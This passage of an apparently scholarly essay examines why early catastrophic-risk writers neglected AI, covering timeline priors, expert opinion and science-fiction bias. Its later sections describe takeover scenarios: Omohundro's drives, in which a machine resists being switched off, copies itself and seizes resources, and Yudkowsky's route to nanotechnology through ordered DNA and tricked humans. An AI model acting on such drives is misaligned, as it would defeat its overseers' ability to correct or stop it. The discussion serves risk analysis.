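| Chance of success in the first year | Success by 2034 | Success by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 38% | 66% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 40% |
| 1 in 300 | 8% | 22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 8% |

The result depends far more on the starting assumption than on the failures. In the 1 in 300 row, the chance of success within thirty years was 9.1 per cent in 1956, before any work had been done. After 48 years of failure, the chance within the next thirty is still 8.0 per cent. Someone who expected the job to take centuries learns very little from half a century of failure. As Davidson concluded, anyone who gives AI a very low chance in the next few decades must be relying mainly on a belief that it was extremely hard to begin with. That belief may be correct, but the missed deadlines do not show that it is.

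A sceptic might answer that the failures are evidence that human-level AI is impossible. Replying to comments on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson showed that the strength of this evidence depends on how soon one would otherwise have expected success. Suppose someone in 1956 put 20 per cent on "impossible" and the other 80 per cent on Laplace's rule. By 2004 the failures would have raised "impossible" to 92 per cent and left only a 3 per cent chance of success by 2034. With a first-year chance of 1 in 100 instead of Laplace's rule, those figures would be 27 per cent and 12 per cent. Fifty years of failure is therefore strong evidence against people who expected success within a year or two, who were more or less the people whose predictions everyone remembered, but weak evidence against someone who expected the work to take a long time.

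The model is crude because it treats every year as an equal attempt, though far more people with far faster computers were working on AI in 2004 than in 1956. When Davidson counted attempts by researchers' time or computing power instead of by the calendar, his estimates rose by a factor of two to four. The model also ignores any evidence about how close researchers were. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the approach "useless", arguing that it makes no sense to speak of a clear first attempt at building AI with a definite chance of success. That is a fair reason not to put much trust in any one row of the table. But the argument from missed deadlines also depends on counting failures, so anyone who thinks the count is meaningless has to give up that argument too.

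Even the lowest row gives an 8 per cent chance that human-level AI arrives this century. That figure covers only its arrival, not whether it would kill anyone. A writer could still leave AI out because it would probably be harmless, but the AI winters are not evidence of that.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky agreed with most observers that AI is hard, but he denied that this explained the field's embarrassing record of failed promises. Building a star out of hydrogen is also hard, he wrote, yet astronomers don't have a terrible reputation for promising stars and failing to produce them. He argued that AI researchers had made such promises because it was "very easy for people to think they know" more about AI than they do.

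He then applied this to safety. An engineer who certifies a bridge for 30-tonne lorries has chosen a design she can analyse and added a margin for error. An alchemist who hoped to turn lead into gold could not explain in this way why his recipe should work; he only wished strongly that it would. Yudkowsky thought many early AI researchers had been closer to the alchemist. He imagined successors who finally got an intelligent program to work by piling up methods they did not deeply understand. They would then assume it would be friendly, with the same vague confidence their predecessors had that their programs would be intelligent. He thought that ignorance alone would not be fatal if the builders recognised it.

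In answering the argument from missed deadlines, Yudkowsky attacked the step from "they keep failing" to "we are safe". If researchers fail because they misjudge what their programs will do, the same misjudgement would be dangerous once a program worked. His reply does not rule out that a field that misunderstands its own work may take a very long time to succeed.

Yudkowsky's example of alchemy was the belief that a layered neural network would be intelligent if researchers trained it by backpropagation, a method that traces each error back through the layers and adjusts the connections. Today's leading systems are neural networks that companies train this way, on a scale nobody attempted in 2006, so the approach he gave as an example of wishful thinking has worked. But its success came about much as he had feared, because engineers can describe the training procedure exactly but still understand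 only parts of what goes on inside the trained network.

### Asking the people who build it

A judge or a cosmologist who has to assess AI will reasonably want to know what computer scientists think. In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* that robots, nanotechnology and genetic engineering might leave no place for humans. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who both knew the technology well, answered him the same month. Brown was chief scientist of Xerox and directed its research centre in Palo Alto, where engineers were building shape-changing robots. Duguid was a researcher at Berkeley who advised the centre.

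In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) called worries about robots "premature". They argued that software agents were good at tasks that people do badly, such as sorting data, and bad at tasks that required judgement, so the agents would complement people rather than compete with them. Robots, they said, could not learn in any significant way, and without learning they would not acquire common sense. Computer science was "about as far as it ever was" from a machine with the language, learning, common sense or social skills of a five-year-old. They thought futurists overlooked these limits by counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every step after the first as trivial.

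In a longer version published the next year, *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) described strong AI as "forever-just-around-the-next-corner" and compared such forecasts to software that companies announce and never ship. They softened the line about the five-year-old to "almost as far". They also cited a conference on humanoid robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2000, where experts rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings on a scale from zero to five, and collectively answered zero. The question had no time limit, so this answer went further than calling the danger remote. A writer who wanted to defer to roboticists would still have had to choose among them, because Moravec, who had worked on robots for decades, expected them to surpass people by the middle of the twenty-first century.

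Brown and Duguid were largely right about the limits of existing machines in 2000, but wrong to expect those limits to last for "a long time to come". A little over twenty years later, machines that learn could hold conversations well beyond the range of a five-year-old. Social skills and common sense are harder to measure, and robots still dance poorly with a partner.

Brown and Duguid's broader argument has held up better, but it doesn't justify neglecting AI. They recalled that experts in 1974 had predicted some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, and about 100 were operating. Protesters, regulators and worried neighbours had slowed the technology down, and they expected society to restrain dangerous machines in the same way. They acknowledged that this requires somebody to raise the alarm. In their view, Thomas Malthus and H. G. Wells had helped to prevent the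 futures they predicted by warning people about them, and Joy deserved thanks for doing the same. They even advised nanotechnologists to consult the public early, although useful devices were "probably decades away", and a catalogue writer who followed that advice would have included AI.

The profession came closer to giving an official answer in 2008, when the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) set up a panel on the long-term future of the field. AAAI lists 25 members, nearly all prominent AI researchers. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell chaired the panel. Other members included Tom Mitchell, who wrote a standard textbook on machine learning, Sebastian Thrun, whose team had won a desert race for driverless cars, and Andrew Ng, then at Stanford. The panel's instructions named Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity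 as ideas to consider. After months of discussion, 19 members met at Asilomar in California in February 2009.

In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, an interim report, Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote that the panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and any large-scale loss of control. The group that studied these fears suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turning attention to practical, shorter-term problems. One such problem was software that might study a person for a long time and then attack covertly. The panel sensibly recommended preparing for such attacks before criminals tried them.

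In the interim report, the chairs referred to "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" but did not explain why an intelligence explosion was unlikely, and they gave no probabilities or dates. Some panelists wanted more work on defining an intelligence explosion, and the chairs thought technical research would probably improve understanding of how likely one was. This is hard to reconcile with the plan to reassure the public. If an intelligence explosion still needed a definition and its likelihood still needed study, the panel's confidence must have come from general experience of the field. Horvitz and Selman described that experience when they compared their meeting with the one molecular biologists had held at Asilomar in 1975. The biologists had faced sudden, fast progress in altering genes, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress "somewhat disappointing in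 its pace", given earlier hopes.

The researchers' doubts were based partly on the field's missed deadlines, so a writer who treated its failures and the experts' scepticism as separate reasons to ignore AI would have counted some of the same evidence twice. Researchers also had professional reasons to sound cautious after the 1980s, since their field had lost money and respect over its bold claims.

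The panel reported in August 2009, too late to influence any of the five main texts, but it is good evidence of what AI researchers would have told a catalogue writer who asked. We can again only guess whether Posner or Rees did ask them and left AI aside because of the answer.

### Researchers who changed their minds

In 2023 several leading AI researchers publicly changed their minds. Geoffrey Hinton, who had done as much as anyone to develop neural networks, left Google that May to speak freely about the dangers. He had thought that machines smarter than people were thirty to fifty years away or more, but no longer did. The other main reason for his concern was that many copies of one program can each be trained on different material and then share what they have learned almost at once, which people cannot do. Hinton also noticed that language models had far fewer connections than a brain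 yet contained far more knowledge than any one person, so he suspected that backpropagation might be a better learning method than the brain's own.

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that he had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could come within a few years or a couple of decades. He also acknowledged that he had found the case for danger hard to take to heart, partly because nobody wants to believe that their own work may do great harm. This matters for deference because it gives experts a motive, which outsiders lack, to discount the danger.

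Both men had substantially revised their predicted dates. Before 2023, either could have sincerely told a writer on catastrophe that there was no need to worry yet. The writer might easily have taken this to mean that AI was safe, when it was mostly a forecast that AI was distant.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, the single sentence that Schneier signed, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it. So did Eric Horvitz, fourteen years after he co-chaired the AAAI panel. His signature doesn't prove that he had come to expect an intelligence explosion, since he could have thought one unlikely and still wanted governments to guard against it, but signing was very different from campaigning to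 reassure the public.

Andrew Ng, who had sat on the same panel, did not sign the statement. In 2015 he had compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. After the statement appeared, he replied that the existential risks on his mind were pandemics, climate change and asteroids, and that people should develop AI faster because it would help to solve them. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and had helped to build the cheque-reading networks of the 1990s, did not sign either. He argues that language models understand too little of the physical world to reach human-level intelligence, and that an intelligent machine would have no drive to dominate anyone unless its designers built one in.

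Many of LeCun's colleagues shared at least his doubts about the method. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* cites an AAAI report from March 2025 in which 76 per cent of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. But the question concerned one method, and a researcher could give that answer while expecting a different method to succeed soon. LeCun himself still appeals to the field's past failures, saying that generation after generation of AI researchers since the 1950s has wrongly believed that its latest technique would lead to human-level intelligence.

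## The association with science fiction

Robots that turn on their makers were familiar from novels and films long before anyone listed AI among global dangers. This association could have discouraged writers from treating AI as a serious danger. Some may have feared for their reputations, since a scholar who warns of a robot takeover can sound like someone describing *The Terminator*. Others may have reasoned that films make robot wars seem more likely than they are, and lowered their estimates to compensate. Still others may have mistaken the film version for the real claim, and rejected it because they did not believe that a machine could be conscious or hate anybody.

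### The visionary fringe

In *Our Final Century*, Rees placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe". He later compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to lift the faithful to heaven. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, report both remarks and call Rees's scepticism "perfectly reasonable". They argue that the ideas were still pure speculation, with no formal framework or observations to support such grand claims. Rees also contributed to *The Era of Global Risk*, the collection in which their chapter appeared, which may help explain their gentle verdict, but the reason they give is fair.

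It is a reason for disbelief, though, and a catalogue of dangers can include things its author does not believe will happen. Rees also grouped Kurzweil with Vinge, although their views were quite different. Kurzweil predicted that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years' worth of technological progress, and was optimistic about controlling the machines. Vinge warned that a singularity could mean the "physical extinction of the human race" if people could neither prevent nor confine it. Believers welcome the Rapture, so the comparison suits Kurzweil's hopes much better than Vinge's fears. In a 1950 paper that Burden and colleagues quote, Turing had admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his own views, but he thought conjectures important because they "suggest useful lines of research".

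Rees's remarks show that he had a low opinion of the singularity, not that he worried about his own standing. There is slightly better evidence that Posner worried about his. According to Rosen, Posner was quick to assure readers that he had not become "an apocalyptic visionary", and Rosen still complained of the book's "peculiar unreality". But both comments were about the whole book, including the parts on asteroids. If Posner feared ridicule, it did not stop him from publishing on catastrophe, and it can't easily explain why he would single out AI.

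Bostrom seems to have been hardly worried that discussing artificial intelligence would sound like science fiction. The third entry in his 2002 list of ways humanity could suddenly go extinct was that we live in a computer simulation and somebody shuts it down. He acknowledged that some readers might find it "frivolous" to list this next to nuclear war, but replied that until someone refuted the argument for it, leaving it out would be "intellectually dishonest".

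Scholars may also avoid imaginary technologies out of concern for method rather than reputation. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) suggests that experimental scientists are reluctant to study how people would behave with technologies that don't exist yet because it is so hard to get valid results. A careful writer around 2000 could have had the same concern about AI without being embarrassed by the subject. Since either this concern or fear of ridicule could lead to a short entry on AI, damage to reputation remains an inferred reason.

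### Good-story bias

Bostrom argued for distrusting dramatic scenarios because of what he called "good-story bias". If people's sense of which futures are realistic comes partly from television, films and novels, they will tend to overestimate the probability of whatever makes a good story, because it feels familiar. He asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly dies out, without warning and without a successor. Such an ending might be much more probable than one in which human heroes drive off "monsters or robot warriors", but it would be less entertaining. Anyone who suspects this bias should therefore give slightly less credence to exciting scenarios and slightly more to boring ones.

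Bostrom advised giving less weight to stories in which robots attack and people win, though a hasty reader could easily take this as advice to give less weight to AI risk in general. In his own example of AI going wrong, a machine turns the solar system into a calculator. That scenario has no battle and no heroes, and is closer to the kind that films leave out. He thought the correction would shift probability towards the existential risks that are hardest to turn into appealing stories, and might even raise the total risk.

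For example, suppose someone gives a 4 per cent chance to a robot war that humans win, 1 per cent to a robot war that wipes humans out, and 1 per cent to a machine that wipes them out without a war. She decides that films have misled her, so she halves her estimates for the two wars and doubles her estimate for extinction without a war. Her estimate for AI trouble of any kind falls from 6 per cent to 4.5 per cent, but her estimate for extinction by AI rises from 2 per cent to 2.5 per cent.

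The argument has weak points. Bostrom introduced the bias with "suppose", cited no experiment that measured it, and described the evidence on how people misjudge risks in general as ambiguous. He also gave no way to tell how large the correction should be. The correction only helps people whose estimates are too high. People who laugh at the idea of dangerous machines because it reminds them of a film already estimate the risk too low, and a further discount would make their error worse.

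### Fiction that came true

In 1914 H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel in which aeroplanes drop "atomic bombs" on cities. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932 and thought of the nuclear chain reaction the following year. Wells got the mechanism wrong, since his bombs went on exploding long after they landed, but he was right that such weapons were possible. In 1930, a critic who dismissed Wells's ideas because they came from novels would have been right about his invading Martians but wrong about atomic bombs, so an idea's origin in fiction is not much use for judging whether it is possible.

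Probability theory gives a more exact version of this point:

odds after hearing the stories = odds before × (chance of such stories if the danger is real ÷ chance of such stories if it is not)

If novelists would have written about robot rebellions whether or not machines could rebel, the stories are equally probable in either case, and the ratio of the two probabilities is 1. Someone who thought the danger 5 per cent likely before seeing a film about it should still think it 5 per cent likely afterwards. Szilard's case suggests a small exception, because a story may inspire someone to build the thing it describes.

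Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, distinguish "intrinsic" causes of worry, which supply new evidence about a danger, from "extrinsic" ones, such as films, which don't. They argue that Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, has a charisma that climate change lacks, and that people have only a "finite pool of worry" to divide between the two. They think people therefore risk worrying too much about superintelligence. But embarrassment about *The Terminator* is also extrinsic, so it doesn't justify worrying less. Agar and Vilaça also say they don't analyze how likely a hostile superintelligence is, and without that analysis they can't show that people worry about it too much.

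Posner's book is a good test of whether writers chose which hazards to keep based on their association with fiction. Posner wrote that Margaret Atwood's *Oryx and Crake*, a novel about human extinction in a world of bioterrorism and uncontrolled technology, inspired the book. In the early chapters, Parson found "detailed and affectionate accounts" of two nightmares, one from Atwood's novel and the other from *The Matrix*, a film in which machines have enslaved humanity. Posner then set the machines aside and kept bioterrorism and climate change, each of which Parson or Rosen associates with the novel. He also kept the accelerator accident, which Parson compared to "Ice-9", a fictional form of ice in Kurt Vonnegut's *Cat's Cradle* that melts only at 114°F.

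At least three of the four hazards that Posner studied at length had well-known counterparts in fiction. He also wrote several affectionate pages about fictional machines. The existence of films about AI therefore can't fully explain why he dropped the subject.

### Conscious, hostile machines

*The Matrix* may still have affected what Posner thought the danger was. In a passage that Rosen quotes, Posner imagined robots using "mind-control technologies to extinguish any possibility of revolt". This scenario assumes that the machines have a use for slaves and a reason to fear revolt. Each added assumption makes a story less probable, even if it makes the story more vivid. Someone who judged the danger of AI by the chance of something like *The Matrix* would have been judging one very detailed version of that danger.

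The political scientist Drezner suggests in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* that people, even AI experts, use films in this way because history offers few examples of world-ending events, particularly ones caused by new technology. The available films are mostly about machines that resemble people. *Position* (2024), a paper against exaggerated claims for AI, cites a study of robots in the 134 most highly rated science-fiction films on IMDb. Of the 108 robots studied, 74 had a human shape, and 68 of those could interact with people at almost a human level.

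Most people have seen such robots. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites an American poll from 2016 in which only 19 per cent of respondents had seen none of several films about AI. In another survey it cites, 58 per cent said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* reports that film is the topic people most often raise with researchers who work with robots.

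Scholars sometimes argue with the films too. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) complains that critics of the singularity often attack film plots as if they were scientific hypotheses, and that some have even attributed these plots to authors who had tried to distance themselves from them.

A machine doesn't have to be conscious to be dangerous, because it can do harm by pursuing a mistaken goal, without any hostility. Bostrom's 2002 entry on superintelligence assumes neither feelings nor malice. It is surprisingly hard to find a catalogue writer who concluded that machines could never be dangerous because they could never be conscious. Leslie is the obvious candidate, since he doubted that computers could be conscious, but this doubt only made the prospect of their replacing people seem worse to him.

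A related assumption is common among AI researchers today. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with training or experience in AI. Thirty-seven per cent agreed that future AIs "will be tools without their own goals or drives". Those who agreed also tended to think that people overstate catastrophic risks and that we can always switch off a badly behaved AI. Sixty-three per cent of respondents had at most heard of the opposing argument, "instrumental convergence", and many had never come across it. It holds that machines with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on.

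Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and a correlation can't show which belief came first. He also didn't ask where respondents got their picture of AI. Some of these researchers may think of AI as a tool because they build tools for a living, not because they are reacting against Skynet.

### Experiments on fiction and fear

No experiment can establish how films affected Posner's or Rees's views. Few experiments have tested how films affect the general public, and most of those came long after the catalogues.

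The most direct test concerned autonomous weapons. In Good Authority, the political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young described a representative survey of 1,000 Americans. They asked half the sample which popular films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots, before asking about autonomous weapons. The other half answered in the reverse order. Carpenter and Young also varied whether the questions called the weapons "killer robots". Neither the reminder of science fiction nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially after the reminder, but this applied only to the keenest fans.

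Films may have made the fans more afraid, or people who already think about dangerous machines may watch more films.

Film robots are portrayed partly through human-like language, and *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such language changes people's views of AI. In the experiment, 718 Americans read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions before and after reading about matters such as losing control of AI. The wording made little or no difference. Another 97 people read articles that warned explicitly of catastrophe, and their views changed substantially. A single reading can evidently change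 opinions, but the claims in the text affected these readers much more than human-like wording did.

Explicit warnings also worked in three experiments that political scientists at the University of Zurich ran with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. The experiments tested whether headlines about an AI catastrophe distract people from present problems such as discrimination and misinformation. The headlines increased fear of a catastrophe, but participants remained much more worried about the present problems. This counts a little against the idea of a finite pool of worry, although Agar and Vilaça were thinking of climate change.

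Stories can also raise concern about AI. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes a project led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people read short stories about deepfakes, harmful chatbots and other risks. Every story raised concern, and those about one identifiable victim raised it more than those that gave statistics. However, these stories were realistic, unlike science fiction about robot wars.

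Interviews suggest that people can enjoy robot films without believing them. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) asked 60 students in Budapest to imagine a very bad future with AI, however unlikely, and separately asked what they actually expected. Many described the bad future by naming films. One said only "Like the Matrix!" The students did not usually expect the film plots to come true, but they thought milder versions of the same problems might.

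The reputational explanation assumes that a reminder of *The Terminator* makes people take a serious warning less seriously. None of these studies tested that assumption, and there is very little evidence about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such reminders do have this effect, because killer-robot films leave audiences with the impression that an AI takeover belongs with "superhero villains". They tested campaign messages on 1,063 people, and existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. But they did not vary whether people were reminded of a film, and they suggest several other reasons for the result, such as people's reluctance to think about death.

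### The same charges twenty years later

The words Rees used in 2003 reappeared in 2023, when a *Washington Post* article described fears of extinction by AI as the product of thought experiments "at the fringes of tech culture". It quoted critics who said the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research". A *Nature* editorial had just dismissed the same fears as "fearmongering narratives". The philosopher Price (2023) replied to both in *Big Bang, Low Bar* and thanked Rees for his comments.

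Price's principle is that the more disastrous a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Hospital emergency departments already admit many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is so much worse than a false alarm. For the same reason, Price argues, the burden of proof falls on those who want to dismiss the risk of extinction. He uses commercial aviation as a rough guide to how much risk is acceptable. With some 100,000 flights a day and about three serious accidents a year, the risk is around one in ten million per flight, and he thinks we should tolerate no more than that for a danger to the whole species.

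Price also warns against trusting a reassuring number just because an institution supplies it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman surveyed engineers afterwards, and they put the risk at about one in 100.

The principle is demanding when applied to the early catalogues. By the estimate Parson gives, asteroids cause an average of 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, nearly all of them in very rare large impacts. The world had about 6.4 billion people in 2004, so a danger that would kill everybody matches the lower asteroid figure if its average chance is one in 6.4 million a year. To include asteroids and leave out AI on this measure, a writer had to be confident that the chance of AI killing everybody was smaller than that.

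Almost any imagined danger could meet a standard this low. Agar and Vilaça point out that a group of friends could think up many horrible ends for humanity in an hour, and that in 1910 people feared the tail of Halley's Comet. Price would presumably answer that we should listen to experts, and he cites Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, among the leading researchers who were worried about AI by 2023. Far fewer researchers of that standing had spoken up when Rees and Posner were writing. Price's principle gave them a good reason to look into the matter properly, but no reason to believe Vinge.

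In *Insidious Imaginaries*, a long critique posted online in February 2026 and presented the year before, the Belgrade artist and researcher Dejan Grba (2025) argues that science fiction and religious longing still run through writing about AI risk. Generations of engineers grew up on Arthur C. Clarke, Isaac Asimov and William Gibson, and some university courses use science fiction to teach AI. Grba thinks this can make certain ideas respectable whether or not they are sound. He says that in many stories about the future, one can replace "superintelligence" with "magic" or "deity" without changing the meaning. He also criticizes Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* for describing how a superintelligent machine might take over without explaining how it could arise.

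Grba does find it plausible that engineers could hand critical tasks to powerful systems they can't adequately control, and he thinks companies are already doing something similar with flawed systems. He also suspects the motives behind some warnings. Leading AI companies argue that only prominent developers with strong internal controls should be licensed to build the most advanced systems, which would benefit established companies.

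His point about shared reading matters more than it may seem. If a hundred researchers fear superintelligence because they all loved the same novels, their agreement is much weaker evidence than a hundred independent opinions. That is a reason to give less weight to how many researchers agree, and it would have applied to Moravec and to Vinge, who wrote science fiction himself. But it doesn't weaken the arguments themselves. Bostrom's book does have a chapter on possible routes to superintelligence, though none is detailed enough for an engineer to follow. And Grba's word test fails on Good's 1965 argument, which needs only a machine that is better than people at designing machines. Engineers can give a machine a design problem and compare its work with their own, while nobody has a way to measure how close a deity is to arriving.

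## The missing steps from computer to catastrophe

Someone comparing real hazards can't skip the steps between a computer in a laboratory and a worldwide threat as easily as a novelist can, because the usual way to describe a hazard is to trace it from cause to effect. Beard and Torres call this the "etiological approach", from the medical term for the study of causes. Writers sort dangers by what sets them off, such as an asteroid or an engineered virus, and then map the links between that trigger and mass death, which lets people look for a link to break. Leslie and Bostrom both worked this way, and Bostrom and Cirkovic used the same principle to arrange their 2008 volume.

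Nuclear war is well suited to step-by-step study. Bombs set cities on fire, the fires carry soot into the stratosphere, the soot blocks sunlight, harvests fail, and people starve even in countries that were not bombed. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four other scientists published a model of this process, which the atmospheric scientist Richard Turco named "nuclear winter". One specialist could study how much of a city burns, and another how much a cold summer reduces a harvest, without either having to assess the whole sequence.

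Beard and Torres point out that the method works only when a disaster has one or a few possible paths, which researchers can model fairly simply. A danger with many possible paths, none of them well understood, tends to look smaller than it is, because a sceptic can take each path separately and find it unlikely.

### Nuclear war and superintelligence in the same list

In his 2002 entry on AI, Bostrom wrote that people might give the first superintelligence goals that lead it to annihilate humanity, "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so". That clause takes the place of the fires, the soot and the failed harvests:

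| Link | Nuclear war | Superintelligence, in the 2002 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Governments launch their missiles | Programmers give a machine the wrong goal |
| First physical effect | Cities burn | None described |
| Spread | Soot blocks sunlight over much of the world | The machine converts the solar system into a calculator, by unstated means |
| Why people can't stop it | Nobody can remove the soot | The machine is much cleverer than they are |
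| Cause of death | Famine | The machine uses all the matter, including people |

The nuclear entry also leaves out steps between war and extinction. Bostrom asked whether an all-out war would really exterminate humankind, and first answered that nobody could be sure it wouldn't. He said the climatic effects were not well known and mentioned nuclear winter only in passing. But many readers in 2002 had heard of nuclear winter and could fill in the missing steps from memory, which hardly anyone could do for a superintelligence.

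A hazard can have a complete path to catastrophe and still be very unlikely. Under physics disasters, Bostrom described an accelerator that makes a tiny black hole, which sinks to the centre of the Earth and starts to swallow the planet, though he thought current theories ruled such accidents out. A clear path makes a danger easier to explain and check, which may be enough for writers to give it more space.

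A sceptical reader of the AI entry in 2003 would have wanted answers to four questions:

1. Why would a machine have harmful goals if nobody wanted it to?
2. How would software act on the physical world?
3. Why couldn't people correct the machine or switch it off?
4. Why would the harm reach everybody, and not just one company or one city?

Partial answers existed, but a reader had to know where to look. Irving Good, for example, had suggested in 1970 how a machine might get around operators who stood ready to cut its power. As of January 2006, Yudkowsky could find no major works on the subject to cite in his chapter for the 2008 volume. He also acknowledged that readers might be tempted to ignore AI because it was the "hardest to discuss" of the risks in the book.

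That is good evidence that the gap existed, but we can only infer that it was why Posner and Rees treated AI as a remote or minor danger. This explanation fits Posner only in part. He gave many pages to the particle collider, and physicists had explained in detail how an accident there would destroy the Earth and why it almost certainly wouldn't happen. But he set aside self-copying nanomachines along with superintelligent machines, even though there was a fairly detailed account of how a nanomachine accident could lead to extinction.

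### Harmful goals without malice

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom gave the best-known answer to the first question. He imagined a superintelligence whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible. It would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, because a well-meaning team of programmers had made a big mistake in designing its goal.

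Bostrom argued that a very clever machine would have no reason to drop a silly goal such as making paperclips. It would judge its options by the goals it had at the time, and changing its goal would lead to fewer paperclips. He used the same argument to reassure readers that a well-designed machine would keep its good goals. He wrote that a friend who wants to turn into somebody who would hurt you is not your friend. On balance, he favoured building superintelligence as soon as people could do it with great care, because it could help with other dangers such as nanotechnology.

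To explain how competent programmers could make a mistake like the one in the paperclip example, Yudkowsky told a story about a neural network that the US Army supposedly trained to find camouflaged tanks. The network sorted the researchers' photographs perfectly, including some it had not seen in training, but failed when the Army tested it on others. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky warned that the story might be apocryphal. His point was that training examples can fit more than one rule, and that the difference between the rules may stay hidden until circumstances change.

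Yudkowsky applied this to a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. Hibbard had suggested teaching machines to recognise happiness in faces and voices, then rewarding more advanced machines for making people happy. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine might count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smiling human. While the machine was weak, it could produce smiles only by pleasing people, so its makers would see nothing wrong. Once it was powerful enough, it might fill the galaxy with microscopic smileys.

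### From thinking to acting

The chapter *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008) addressed a much wider audience than Yudkowsky's earlier online writing had reached. He thought people underestimated AI because the word "intelligence" made them picture a brilliant professor with no money or power. They might therefore expect anyone holding a gun to defeat a clever machine, but Yudkowsky pointed out that inventing guns took intelligence. Early humans had no impressive claws or teeth, and nothing about them suggested that their descendants would drive tanks.

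Yudkowsky then described how software might gain the ability to act in the physical world. The machine first learns to design proteins that fold into useful shapes. It emails the corresponding DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order, and pays or tricks somebody into mixing the vials that arrive. The proteins assemble themselves into a primitive microscopic factory, which builds better ones until the machine has molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky guessed that this might take a week. A machine that thought a million times faster than a person would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds, so a week would give it the equivalent of more than 19,000 years to plan. It wouldn't need to hate people to harm them, since "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

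Yudkowsky called the route imaginary and warned that every added detail makes a story less probable, so anyone who asks for the missing steps is asking for a less probable story. Suppose a route has five steps and each has an even chance of working. The chance that all five work is ½⁵, or about 3 per cent, and a sceptic can fairly call that route unlikely. But if the machine had twenty such routes, all independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46 per cent. In practice the routes would not be independent, because nearly all of them require a machine that can make and carry out long plans without attracting attention. If no machine can do that, adding more routes hardly raises the chance that one will work.

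Yudkowsky also argued that predicting an outcome doesn't always require knowing the steps. A visitor whose friend drives him through an unfamiliar city can't predict the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive at the airport. Similarly, he argued, it can be easier to know where a capable planner will end up than how it will get there. This is a good reply to someone who insists on an exact route. But the visitor knows that the city has an airport and that roads lead to it. Nobody in 2008 knew whether there was any way for a computer to gain control of the world, and this was what the sceptics doubted.

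### Why people might fail to switch it off

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the most general answer to the third question in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), where he argued that machines with harmless goals could still behave harmfully unless their designers took great care. He posted the paper in November 2007 and presented it the following March, a few months before the 2008 volume came out. Leslie, Posner and Rees had all published their catalogues by then.

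In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his presentation, Omohundro gave the example of a chess-playing robot. He said that a sufficiently powerful one would break into other machines to copy itself, try to steal resources, and resist anyone who tried to unplug it. The robot cannot win games without power, so it has a reason to stay on. More computers, energy and materials would help it win more games, so it has a reason to acquire them. If its goal changed, it would play less chess, so it would protect the goal. Almost any other goal would lead to the same behavior. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", by which he meant that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

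The argument depends on the robot's choices being consistent. Omohundro gave the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person could drive in circles forever, using up fuel for no gain. According to a theorem in economics, an agent that can't be exploited in this way must act as if it were maximising the average value of some measure of success, which economists call a utility function. Omohundro expected self-improving machines to find and remove such inconsistencies in themselves.

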